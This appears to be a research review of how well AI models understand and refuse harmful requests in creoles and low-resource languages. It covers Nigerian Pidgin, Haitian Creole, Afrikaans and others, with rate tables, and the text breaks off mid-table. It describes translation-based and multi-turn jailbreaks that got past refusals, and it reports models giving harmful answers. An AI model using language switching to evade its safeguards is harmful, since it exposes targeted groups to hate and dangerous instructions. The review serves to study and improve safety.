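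For *Une étude pilote sur l'affinage des modèles TTS créoles*, Strickland, Evrard and Fedchenko (2026) recorded about half an hour of one speaker in Nigerian Pidgin and another half hour in Guadeloupean Creole, then used the recordings to adapt text-to-speech models first trained on English, French or Yoruba. The French models did best for both creoles, even though Nigerian Pidgin has English vocabulary, and the Yoruba models did worst. Strickland and colleagues call the results partly inconclusive, and their listening tests were informal. They suggest that the range of permitted sound sequences and the regularity of spelling may matter as well as ancestry. The experiment tested pronunciation, so it is only indirect evidence about understanding, but Nigerian Pidgin is another case where the lexifier was not the best starting point.

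### Translating creoles

Researchers have tested translation in more creoles than they have any other ability. BLEU, a common score from 0 to 100, measures how many short sequences of words a machine translation shares with a human one. Another score, chrF, does the same with sequences of letters, and chrF++ combines letters and words.

Shurtz and colleagues collected translated sentences for 41 creoles and trained translation models on them together. The models scored high on some languages with very little data. With only 321 sentence pairs in Vincentian Creole, they reached a BLEU score of up to 55.5 into English. Miskito Coast Creole, from Nicaragua, reached 43.7 with 391 pairs. They doubt that a model trained on one such language alone could have done this, and credit transfer between related languages.

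I would not put much weight on these two scores alone, because the test sets had only about 50 sentences, drawn at random from the same small collections as the training sentences.

Shurtz and colleagues suspect that some of their highest scores come from models fitting their data too closely. A model with no training examples for translating between Papiamento and Spanish scored only 4.1 out of 100 on chrF, even though the two languages are related and share a lot of vocabulary.

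Scores also depend heavily on the kind of text. Shurtz and colleagues mention an earlier Haitian model, trained mainly on religious writing, that scored 68.0 on religious text and 14.7 on text in the style of Wikipedia. For *CreoleVal*, Lent and colleagues tested translation into Haitian on educational stories. A model that had scored 45.2 on an older set of sentences scored only 14.7 on the stories. Their own model, trained on Bibles and other religious texts, scored 22.0 but tended to insert religious content that was not in the original.

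The score of 14.7 was for translation from English into Haitian. The equivalent model for translation from French scored 11.8, so Haitian's closeness to French did not visibly help the model write Haitian, although the two models may have had different amounts of training text.

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) added a competition for creoles in 2025. Robinson, Bizon Monroc and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the First Shared Task for Creole Language Machine Translation*, report that the competition's baseline, a version of Shurtz and colleagues' model, had been trained on some of the test sentences. For several creoles, they made a second test without those sentences. The table gives the baseline's chrF++ scores for four creoles related to Portuguese.

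| Creole | Into English, first test | Into English, second test | From English, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabuverdianu (Cape Verde) | 93.7 | 56.5 | 50.0 |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 87.7 | 43.0 | 29.3 |
| Sãotomense (São Tomé) | 82.8 | 37.2 | 28.6 |
| Papiamento | 74.6 | 67.8 | 59.3 |

Three of the four scores for translation into English fell by more than a third. Some of the new test sets were very small (the smallest had 23 sentences), so the exact figures are uncertain, but the first test had clearly made the model look far better than it was.

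The model also translated better from all four creoles into English than from English into the creoles. Scores in different target languages are not strictly comparable, but the teams noticed the same tendency. This matters for safety because a model can understand a request in a creole that it writes badly, and a user who also reads English or French can use an answer in that language.

On the second test, the baseline scored 5.8 when translating Principense, a creole with about 200 native speakers, into English, and one team's best system scored 59.7. The team had used extra text in related creoles, and in some versions Portuguese, but it also merged several models, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Portuguese. Another team retrained the baseline on Seychellois and four related French-based creoles, using only data the baseline had already seen. Its best score was 59.0, against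 57.7 for the baseline, and Robinson and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. Related languages seem to help most when they add text the model has not already learned from.

Only a few of these results involve large language models of the kind behind chatbots. One team built its Mauritian Creole translator on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. *KozKreolMRU WMT 2025 CreoleMT System Description* (2025) reports that the translator scored 28.82 on BLEU from English into Mauritian, 74% more than ChatGPT-4o, which implies a score of about 16.6 for ChatGPT-4o. On the organisers' test, the team's system scored 18.6, well below the baseline's 28.7, so the ranking depends on the test. ChatGPT-4o's low score is also for writing Mauritian, and shows little about how well it reads the language.

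No team entered a system for Haitian Creole in 2025. WMT26 (2026) encourages teams to try large language models this time because they are "under-studied in the Creole language space". It also requires teams to report how much of the test was in their training data. The conference takes place in October 2026.

### How much understanding closeness buys

The reading tests use different scales, but they can be compared by asking how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives the move from English to the other language. If *e* is the English score, *s* the score in the other language and *g* the score from guessing, the share that survives is

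(*s* − *g*) / (*e* − *g*).

For the sentence-pair test, the table uses 86% as the English score. The models scored above that, so the true shares are somewhat lower.

| Language and test | *e* | *s* | *g* | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaican Patois, sentence pairs, no examples | 86 | 67.5 | 33.5 | 65% |
| Jamaican Patois, sentence pairs, about 250 examples | 86 | 76.5 | 33.5 | 82% |
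| Indigenous American languages, no examples | 86 | 42.0 | 33.5 | 16% |
| Indigenous American languages, about 250 examples | 86 | 49.2 | 33.5 | 30% |
| Haitian Creole, stories | 63.3 | 51.6 | 25 | 69% |
| Mauritian Creole, stories | 63.3 | 49.1 | 25 | 63% |

On these tests a creole keeps roughly two-thirds of the model's English ability without any examples, and an unrelated language keeps about a sixth.

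The creole figures are in line with Bafna and colleagues' experiments on artificial relatives, in which altering content words did the most damage. Patois keeps many English content words, and many of its changes are to small words and verb forms, so a moderate loss is about what their results would predict. The match is loose, because they used a different model and different tasks. Losses can be much larger when a task depends on exactly how the parts of a sentence relate, as in the fact-finding test, where the Patois score was less than half the English score.

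Newer models should keep more than two-thirds, though the creole studies include few direct measurements of them. Even two-thirds would be enough for weak refusals to produce the peak in harm described earlier. If *c* is roughly 0.65 and the refusal rate for understood requests stays at the invented 0.35, the harmful response rate is 0.65 × (1 − 0.35), or about 0.42. For an unrelated language with *c* at 0.16, the rate would be only 0.16 even with no refusals.

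The value of *c* will also vary within a single creole. Most of the text that developers have for creoles is religious or educational, but people asking a chatbot for something harmful are likely to write informally, in their own spelling. Of these tests, the Jamaican tweets are probably the most like such requests. On them, the best model still got about one pair in four wrong after 250 examples.

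## Experiments on safety: Nigerian Pidgin and Haitian Creole

The fullest published test of refusals in a creole is Anyanwu and colleagues' October 2026 study of Nigerian Pidgin. They sent models the same harmful requests in English, Pidgin and Yoruba, a Nigerian language unrelated to English. The results show whether models treat Pidgin like English, like an unrelated language, or worse than either. Researchers have run only a few small experiments in Haitian Creole, and apparently none in most other creoles.

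### How the Nigerian study worked

The test contains 400 requests, 100 in each of four groups: hate and abuse, instructions for dangerous or illegal acts, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. Anyanwu and colleagues adapted 172 of them from four existing English test sets, adding Nigerian institutions, ethnic groups and materials, and wrote the other 228. Each request is a single message that, by their account, openly states its harmful purpose.

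A native speaker translated the requests into Pidgin by hand. For Yoruba, Google Translate produced a draft and a linguist corrected it. The English versions are also about Nigeria, so a difference in results between English and Pidgin should come from the language rather than the subject. But speakers mix the two freely, and the researchers did not measure how far the Pidgin wording was from English, so some Pidgin requests may have been close to English.

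The six models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, Qwen3 32B from Alibaba, Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-4o Mini from OpenAI and Aya 101 from Cohere. Aya was trained on 101 languages, including Yoruba.

A keyword search flagged likely refusals, and people confirmed them. Two native speakers of each language then decided whether each answer was harmful, whether it engaged with the request in substance (the study calls this helpfulness, even when the help is harmful) and whether it showed understanding. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.64 and 1.00. Kappa is

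κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is how often the two agreed and *P*ₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. They disagreed on 341 judgements, about 5% of those on harm, helpfulness and understanding, and a third person settled these. The published rates come from a 30% sample of 2,160 answers, which leaves 120 for each model in each language.

### The results in three languages

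Each cell gives the rates for English, Pidgin and Yoruba, in that order. The last row gives the simple mean of the six models.

| Model | Refusal rate | Harmful response rate | Comprehension rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.34 / 0.27 / 0.01 | 0.13 / 0.28 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 / 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.34 / 0.46 / 0.11 | 0.82 / 0.50 / 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 / 0.36 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.74 / 0.68 / 0.31 |
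| GPT-4o Mini | 0.47 / 0.37 / 0.01 | 0.18 / 0.23 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.55 / 0.72 |
| Aya 101 | 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.48 / 0.25 | 0.68 / 0.52 / 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.69 / 0.67 / 0.55 | 0.13 / 0.12 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.92 |
| Average | 0.36 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.26 / 0.31 / 0.19 | 0.79 / 0.68 / 0.40 |

On average, the models refused 36% of the requests in English, 30% in Pidgin and 10% in Yoruba. Nearly all the Yoruba refusals came from Gemini, and the other five models together refused less than 1% of the Yoruba requests.

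Anyanwu and colleagues conclude that safety behaviour learned from English does not transfer to Yoruba or Pidgin. Their figures do not support so strong a conclusion for refusals in Pidgin. Most refusals transferred, and for Gemini and Llama 3.3 70B nearly all did.

The average harmful response rate is still highest in Pidgin, at 0.31, against 0.26 in English and 0.19 in Yoruba. Including Aya makes the peak smaller than it is for the other models. Aya refused only 5% of requests in English, so it had almost no safety behaviour to transfer, and its harmful response rate fell in Pidgin because it understood less. Without Aya, the averages are 0.19 in English, 0.28 in Pidgin and 0.18 in Yoruba.

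### How the six models compare with the predictions

Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B match the exposure prediction, giving harmful responses more often in Pidgin than in English or Yoruba. Qwen's harmful response rate was 0.13 in English, 0.28 in Pidgin and 0.01 in Yoruba, which it hardly understood. With 120 answers per language, the difference between two rates has a margin of error of about ten points. Qwen's 15-point rise from English to Pidgin is outside that margin, but Llama's 12-point rise is at the edge of it. Llama's Pidgin rate is clearly above its Yoruba rate.

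Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful responses about twice as often in Pidgin as in English, but it gave them just as often in Yoruba as in Pidgin. It never refused in Yoruba, and it could process the language well enough to produce harmful responses.

GPT-4o Mini gave harmful responses more often in languages further from English. Its rate was only five points higher in Pidgin than in English, which could be chance, but 23 points higher in Yoruba. It understood Yoruba better than any other model except Gemini, and refused 1% of Yoruba requests, compared with 37% in Pidgin. For this model, Pidgin's closeness to English seems to have helped keep responses safe.

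Aya's harmful response rate fell with distance from English. Gemini's fell only slightly, and Gemini understood nearly everything in all three languages. It refused 67% of requests in Pidgin and 69% in English, as the protection view predicts, but it also refused 55% in Yoruba, so closeness to English can't be the whole reason. In *LSR* (2026), a test of four West African languages, the later Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 55% of requests in Yoruba and 90% in English. That test did not include Pidgin, and it used only 14 prompts per language, so one answer changes a rate by seven points.

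Two of the six models show the peak, and a third shows extra harm in Pidgin without a peak. The differences between models are larger than the average difference between English and Pidgin, so a developer could not predict its own model's behavior from the averages.

### Where the extra harm in Pidgin comes from

Less frequent refusals in Pidgin explain little of the extra harm. Llama 3.3 70B refused almost as often in Pidgin as in English, but the harmful share of the answers it did give rose from 26% in English to 48% in Pidgin. If that share had stayed at 26%, its overall rate of harmful responses in Pidgin would have been 0.17 instead of 0.31.

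Qwen's figures are similar. It refused 27% of requests in Pidgin and 34% in English. The drop in refusals alone would have raised its harmful response rate from 0.13 to about 0.15, but the rate in Pidgin was 0.28. For Llama 3.1 8B, fewer refusals and more harmful answers each explain about half of the rise.

A model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing it, for instance by disputing a stereotype it was asked to promote. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen may do this more often in English than in Pidgin. Counting only refusals would have missed most of the problem in both models.

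The type of request also matters a lot. The table combines all six models and gives the rates in the order English, Pidgin, Yoruba.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural stereotypes | 0.18 / 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.44 / 0.26 |
| Hate and abuse | 0.33 / 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.22 / 0.27 / 0.21 |
| Political manipulation | 0.40 / 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.29 / 0.27 / 0.17 |
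| Dangerous or illegal instructions | 0.52 / 0.52 / 0.12 | 0.27 / 0.27 / 0.12 |

Stereotypes, the type that models refuse least in English, account for more than four-fifths of the average rise in harmful response rate from English to Pidgin. Across the other three types, the average rate is 0.27 in Pidgin and 0.26 in English. For dangerous or illegal instructions, the refusal rate and the harmful response rate are the same in both languages. Models may differ from one another within each type, and the fall in Aya's rate in Pidgin offsets some rises elsewhere in these averages.

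The result for stereotypes may partly reflect the annotators' judgement. Anyanwu and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it promoted a negative or overly positive generalisation about a Nigerian group, and people can easily disagree about where a generalisation becomes harmful. Kappa measures agreement between two people scoring the same language, so it can't show whether the Pidgin annotators were as strict as the English ones. Having bilingual annotators score both versions of each answer would settle this.

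Some of the requests may also be less openly harmful than the study's description suggests. One of its Yoruba examples asks what beliefs exist about followers of traditional religions in Nigeria. A student might ask this, so answering such a question is not necessarily a safety failure.

Models show a similar weakness with hateful content in Singlish, Singapore's English-based contact variety. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) asked six models to turn hateful statements into social media posts. On average, 43% of the Singlish answers were hateful, against 11% in English and 45% in Tamil. The size of the gap is uncertain because the Singlish and English statements were not exact translations of each other, and GPT-4o Mini, one of the tested models, judged the answers.

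### Harm among the requests a model understood

In the earlier model of harm, *U* = *c*(1 − *r*)*h*, a misunderstood request never leads to a harmful answer. If that is true, dividing the harmful response rate by the comprehension rate gives the chance that an understood request gets a harmful answer. This removes the apparent safety that comes from misunderstanding requests.

| Model | English | Pidgin | Yoruba |
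|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.22 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Aya 101 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

When Qwen and the two Llama models understood a request, they were more than twice as likely to give a harmful answer in Pidgin as in English. For Aya, that likelihood hardly changed in any language. Its harmful response rate fell from 0.60 in English to 0.25 in Yoruba because it understood fewer requests. It nearly always gave a harmful answer to those it did understand. Gemini again showed no loss of safety in Pidgin.

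The Yoruba column is much less reliable. Qwen understood only about 10 of its 120 Yoruba requests, so its 0.13 comes from a single harmful answer. Llama 3.1 8B's 1.38 is impossible for a probability. It arose because the annotators marked about 13 of its Yoruba answers as harmful but only about 10 as showing understanding. At least three harmful answers therefore came from requests it had apparently not understood. One possible reason is that this model sometimes repeated the request word for word, and the annotators may have scored the repetition as harmful if it contained a slur, but this is a guess.

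The annotators also seem to have treated refusals differently from model to model when scoring comprehension. GPT-4o Mini's implausibly low English score is even below its Yoruba score (0.72). The annotators may have counted nearly all its English refusals as failures to understand, since its refusal and comprehension rates in English add up to 0.97. If every refusal is instead counted as understood, its comprehension becomes 0.97 in English, 0.92 in Pidgin and 0.73 in Yoruba, a much more believable order. The chance of a harmful answer to an understood request then becomes 0.19, 0.25 and 0.56 respectively, so the model still looks less safe in Pidgin than in English, and far less safe in Yoruba.

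The same correction would not work for Gemini, whose comprehension score was high despite its many refusals. Gemini's scores also conflict with the annotators' instructions, which were to give every refusal a zero for helpfulness. Its English refusal rate (0.69) and helpfulness rate (0.48) add up to 1.17, so at least 17% of its English answers must have counted as both refusals and helpful answers. These may have been partial refusals, which opened by refusing but went on to give useful information.

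### Do models get safer as they learn Pidgin?

Anyanwu and colleagues report that models with better comprehension of Pidgin tended to give harmful responses in Pidgin less often (correlation −0.76). This contradicts another prediction of the exposure view, that harm in Pidgin increases as models get better at it.

That figure comes from six data points. With so few, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The figure also depends heavily on Gemini, which had the best comprehension and the lowest harm. Without Gemini, the correlation weakens to about −0.55. The companies also train their models differently, and one that works hard on languages may also work hard on safety, so a negative correlation would not show that understanding Pidgin makes a model safer.

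The two Llama models make a better comparison because they come from the same developer and differ mainly in size. The larger one understood more Pidgin (0.68 against 0.50), refused much more often in Pidgin (0.36 against 0.08) and gave fewer harmful answers (0.31 against 0.46). In Yoruba the larger model also understood more (0.31 against 0.08), but neither model refused anything, and the larger one gave harmful answers almost three times as often (0.31 against 0.11).

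This is the mismatch that the exposure view describes, but it appears in the distant language. In Pidgin, refusals increased with ability but remained less frequent than in English, where the larger model's harmful response rate was only 0.16. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and because they come from different releases, something other than size may have caused the difference.

### What the Nigerian study leaves open

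Anyanwu and colleagues did not send any harmless requests, so it is hard to tell whether the models recognised harm in Pidgin or reacted to alarming English words. The models refused 52% of dangerous or illegal instructions in both English and Pidgin, which looks like good transfer. But they might also refuse an innocent question about rat poison in both languages, in which case their mistakes would have transferred too.

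*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* shows why it is useful to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The untuned Hausa model that refused every harmful prompt also failed to give a useful answer to 74.4% of harmless ones, and an automated judge rated 96.2% of its refusals as low quality. Harmless questions would also provide a separate estimate of comprehension, which the Pidgin results lack.

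The study tested only single messages. Anyanwu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models were about 71% more vulnerable in English after five turns of conversation than after one. Nobody knows whether Pidgin would add to that effect. Users also often switch between Pidgin and English during a conversation.

The newest model tested came out in 2025, and models current in October 2026 may well understand more Pidgin and Yoruba. The Llama comparison suggests that better understanding could lead to more refusals in Pidgin and more harmful answers in Yoruba, but confirming this would require running the test again on current models. Scoring all 400 answers per language, instead of 120, would cut the margin of error from about ten points to between five and six.

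### Haitian Creole

Some of the earliest evidence for Haitian Creole is a single example. *Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT Reliability Through Multilingual Inquiries* (2023) describes a question about attacking someone that ChatGPT refused to answer in English but answered with practical suggestions when it was translated into Haitian Creole. The example shows that a refusal could fail in Haitian Creole in 2023, but not how often this happened, and the comparison is with English rather than French.

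Kumar, Mardi and colleagues (2026) at Kean University in New Jersey tested Haitian Creole alongside French, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic in *Preliminary Results of LLM Vulnerability Testing in Less Common Languages*. In each language they ran a 20-step script about a bank robbery, previously published in English. One AI agent tried to complete as many of the requests as possible, while a second watched for attempts to get around the safeguards. The team recorded response times and scored the answers on their own experimental scale. They found large differences between languages and models, and no model resisted completely.

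Including French could help locate where safety is lost, but one script is too little evidence. The 20 steps belong to the same conversation, and a model that complies at step 5 is more likely to comply at step 6, so they provide much less evidence than 20 independent tests. A slightly clumsy translation of one step could change everything that follows. The script also covers only one kind of crime, and the Nigerian results differed sharply between kinds of harm. Because the first agent's goal was to complete requests, the results may not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

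*Navigating AI Security*, a student project by Mardi and Kumar, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini Flash in English, French and Haitian Creole, in both text and voice. Mardi and Kumar used about a dozen prompts and modified them in response to the models' answers. This can be a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes the languages hard to compare because the models may not have received equivalent requests in each one.

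A dozen prompts would be too few to compare refusal rates, even with identical requests. If a model refused 10 of 12 requests (83%) in French and 6 of 12 (50%) in Haitian Creole, that would be weak evidence of a real difference, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five if the model treated the two languages the same.

The most relevant recent work on models and Haitian Creole is about culture. In *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, Clervilsson and Guo (2026) had models fill gaps in culturally specific prompts that native speakers had selected, and compared the results with French. The models did worse in Haitian Creole, their results varied more between subjects, and they showed more interference from French.

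They also found that models writing stories tended to portray Haitian characters through hardship and resilience. Resilience is a positive trait, but it becomes a stereotype when repeated in story after story. By the Nigerian study's criteria, an answer that promoted an overly positive generalisation would be harmful. A test made only of harmful requests would not catch this in Haitian Creole, because an innocent request can produce such a story.

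The interference from French shows that models draw on French when they work in Haitian, but it remains unknown whether their refusals in French also carry over. A model could put French words and assumptions into a Haitian answer without applying the judgement it would apply to the same request in French.

### Creoles without a safety test

No published study appears to give refusal rates or harmful response rates for Jamaican Patois, Tok Pisin, Papiamento or Cape Verdean Creole, and none appears to have tested Haitian Creole with enough prompts to compare it properly with French. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), which surveyed safety publications from 2020 to 2024, found more broadly that researchers rarely studied a language other than English on its own.

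Large multilingual tests have not filled the gap. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, supported by GSMA, the association of mobile phone operators, contains 4,216 tests from a public competition. Eight languages, none of them a pidgin or creole, make up 95% of the tests, leaving about 210 for everything else, including any Nigerian Pidgin. Because the organisers kept only prompts that reliably produced unsafe behaviour, the benchmark can help developers find faults but cannot be used to compare how often models fail in different languages.

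Welo Data, a company that sells model evaluations, runs a safety test in 51 languages and reports that all nine models were less safe outside English. It gives one average for 35 low-resource languages, so readers cannot see the result for any creole among them. The company also chose prompts that produced large gaps between English and low-resource languages, and favoured languages with large gaps. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to a typical language, and a creole in which refusals transferred well would have been less likely to be included.

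More adversarial data exists for Nigerian Pidgin than the published results suggest. Anyanwu and colleagues mention the Amplify Initiative, which gathered 8,091 adversarial queries in seven languages, including Pidgin, from 155 experts but did not test models on them.

A useful Haitian study could be fairly small. If a model gave harmful answers to 15% of requests in French and 25% in Haitian, about 250 requests in each language would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. The test should also include English and a set of harmless questions. Native speakers would need to write or check the Haitian text and score the answers.

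The other creoles would test different parts of the theory. In Jamaican Patois, researchers could write each request at several points between everyday Patois and standard English and see where refusals begin to fail. Tok Pisin's spelling disguises its English vocabulary, so if a current model understood it well and refused as often as in English, that would be good evidence that the model's refusals depend on meaning. Papiamento draws on both Portuguese and Spanish, and a model may be safer in one than in the other, so a test would need both as baselines.

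## Comparisons across languages: distance, amount of data and script

Researchers have tested safety in far more standard languages than creoles. If linguistic distance weakens refusals, models should refuse less often in standard languages far from English than in those close to it. But languages close to English usually also have a lot of text online and use the Latin alphabet. German has all three traits and Telugu has none, so if a model refuses more often in German than in Telugu, any of the three could be the reason.

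### The 2023 findings and newer models

Two papers from 2023 did most to establish that safety training fails outside the major languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests and sent them to GPT-4. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), translation into low-resource languages raised the share of requests that got past the model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports that the share for high-resource languages was below 15%. Deng, Zhang, Pan and Bing found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content, even when the user was not trying to get around the safeguards.

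Both papers sorted languages by how much text is available in them, not by how different they are from English. Deng and colleagues call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. This rule puts Afrikaans, a close relative of Dutch, in the same group as isiZulu, which has no close relative among the major languages.

Newer models give harmful answers to single translated requests much less often. In Deng and colleagues' test, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83.5% of requests in Swahili. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent translations of 47 requests from the same test set to seven later commercial models. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language (13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% in isiZulu).

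*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models on 100 harmful requests, machine-translated into seven African languages and corrected by people. GPT-5.2 gave 1 harmful answer in English and 0 to 8 in each African language. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 2 in English and 0 to 10 in each of the others. Smaller models can still fail badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 2 harmful answers in English, 11 in Swahili and 58 in Yoruba.

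Some models give unsafe answers more often in English than in other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million answers in ten languages from 61 combinations of model and sampling settings. In 22 of the 61, English had the highest rate of unsafe answers. The Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and the researchers found that failures to understand explained very little of the difference. The 22 combinations represent fewer than 22 models, because the study ran the same model with several settings. Still, all 16 Grok combinations and all four DeepSeek ones were among them, so the developer seems to matter as well as the language.

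### Ten languages sorted three ways

For *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter sent 200 plainly worded harmful requests to six models in ten languages. The table shows average harmful response rates separately for the four openly available models (two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1) and the two commercial ones (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4).

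| Language | Amount of text | Alphabet | Related to English? | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | Latin | – | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Spanish | High | Latin | Distantly | 8.4% | 4.0% |
| German | High | Latin | Closely | 12.3% | 2.8% |
| Chinese | High | Chinese | No | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | Medium | Arabic | No | 13.9% | 3.8% |
| Korean | Medium | Korean | No | 23.3% | 3.5% |
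| Turkish | Medium | Latin | No | 28.4% | 5.5% |
| Swahili | Low | Latin | No | 33.6% | 5.8% |
| Bengali | Low | Bengali | Distantly | 38.0% | 4.8% |
| Telugu | Low | Telugu | No | 45.6% | 3.3% |

For the open models, the rates follow the amount of text almost perfectly. Distance from English predicts them much less well. Chinese, which is unrelated to English, has a slightly lower rate than German, and Bengali, a distant relative of English, has a higher rate than Arabic, Korean or Turkish. Script doesn't explain the order either, because Turkish and Swahili use the Latin alphabet and still have at least twice the rate of Arabic and Chinese. The commercial models show no pattern.

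The pattern can also depend on the test questions. *Soteria* (2025) reports that a Llama 3.1 model tested on another set, XSafety, had unsafe rates of 12% in English, German and Hindi, 17% in Bulgarian, 13% in Bengali and 11% in Telugu. The smaller Llama 3.1 model in Atil and colleagues' study had a rate of 6% in English and 50% in Telugu.

No published study appears to have measured how unsafe rates change with linguistic distance while holding the amount of data constant. Atil and colleagues come closest. They found a rank correlation of −0.70 between unsafe rates and the models' general accuracy in each language, so models tended to be less safe in languages they handled badly. Accuracy depends on both the amount of data and linguistic distance, so the correlation cannot separate the two. It also covers several models at once, and part of it may reflect that the strongest models are both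 more accurate and safer.

None of the ten languages is a close variety of a major language. The nearest relative of English among them is German, which has several hundred times as much text available as Afrikaans. The results therefore show what happens when a language has little data, but not whether a closely related major language can make up for the shortage.

### Afrikaans and Swahili

A May 2026 preprint by Marx and Dunaiski, from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, comes closer to answering that. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095% of Common Crawl, and both use the Latin alphabet. Afrikaans is close to Dutch and fairly close to English, while Swahili is a Bantu language unrelated to either. A difference in safety between them should therefore reflect closeness to Dutch and English more than amount of data or script.

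The researchers translated two English test sets, one of single requests and one of conversations, with Google Translate. They then translated the results back into English and kept only those that stayed close to the original, which left the 47 single requests and 55 conversations. All the conversations had already drawn harmful answers in English. The researchers first replayed them to the seven models. Native speakers then held their own versions with three of the models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok) and judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the average harmful response rates.

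| Language | Share of web text | Replayed conversations, seven models | Led by native speakers, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 0.0095% | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 0.0095% | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 0.0011% | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 0.0007% | 45.7% | 58.0% |

With native speakers, the Afrikaans rate matched the English one and was 26 points above the Swahili rate. This large gap may not be due to Afrikaans's closeness to English, because the Swahili figure comes from 19 harmful conversations out of 30, all led by one person. Each of the other languages had three people, whose individual results ranged from 29% to 79% in isiZulu and from 37% to 74% in isiXhosa. A different Swahili speaker might have produced a rate close to the Afrikaans one.

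The replayed conversations allow a fairer comparison, because every language had the same 55 conversations with the same seven models. In these, the gap between Afrikaans and Swahili shrinks to seven percentage points (267 of 385 conversations were harmful in Afrikaans and 240 in Swahili), which is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce.

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. Their back-translation scores were higher for Afrikaans than for the other three languages, and rates in isiZulu and isiXhosa rose by 12 to 13 points when native speakers prompted the models themselves. But the rate in English, which needed no translation, rose by 15 points. Some of the rise probably came from people adapting to the model's answers, and some from the choice of models, since the three that the native speakers used did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku,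 which had the lowest replayed rates overall.

Zhang and colleagues also found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular requests were for models to handle safely in a given language than in English. A few bad translations can still distort results. In one case from their study, a request about stealing a car became a request about warming one up.

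Some of the Stellenbosch figures are also inconsistent. The overall rate for conversations led by people is 75.8% in the results and 77.1% in the conclusion. The gain for isiXhosa is 12.3 points in one place and 28.6% in the other.

### Exposed, or understood as well as English

The results do not support the exposure view's prediction of more harm in Afrikaans than in English. The rate of harmful answers was only about one percentage point higher in Afrikaans when native speakers led the conversations, and it was three points lower in the replayed ones. The direction of the difference varied by model. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave harmful answers in 60.0% of the Afrikaans conversations and 52.7% of the English ones, a difference of four conversations. GPT-4o mini did so in 78.2% of the Afrikaans conversations and 83.6% of the English ones.

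The results don't show that refusals carry over to Afrikaans either. The conversations had already defeated refusals in English, so the models had few left to carry over, and *r*, the refusal rate for understood requests in the earlier model, was probably low in every language. When *r* is close to zero, the harmful response rate *c*(1 − *r*)*h* is roughly *ch*, and the test mostly measures how well the model understands and answers. In that case, the results suggest that models follow an Afrikaans conversation about as well as an English one, and a Swahili conversation less well.

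Single requests are a better test of refusals, since newer models refuse most of them in English. Marx and Dunaiski found that language was not a significant predictor of harmful answers to single requests (*p* = 0.089). Language did predict the type of answer when they counted unrelated or nonsensical replies separately (*p* < 0.001), so models gave such replies more often in some languages than in others.

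A *p*-value of 0.089 is weak evidence that language makes no difference, because harmful answers were rare and the test set was small. English also had the lowest harmful response rate in all seven models, which would be unlikely if language had no effect. The Afrikaans rate was below 10% in every model. The Swahili rate was 13.0% in DeepSeek-V3, but that is only about six answers.

The study did not include Dutch, so it cannot separate any safety lost between English and Dutch from any lost between Dutch and Afrikaans.

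### The claim that safety falls with distance

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, claim that safety is weaker in languages further from English. They translated 280 harmful requests into five Indian languages and sent them to GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 32B. They used a fourth model to judge whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The rates below are averages over the three models.

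| Language | Family | Script | Refusal rate | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | Latin | 39.3% | 4.7% |
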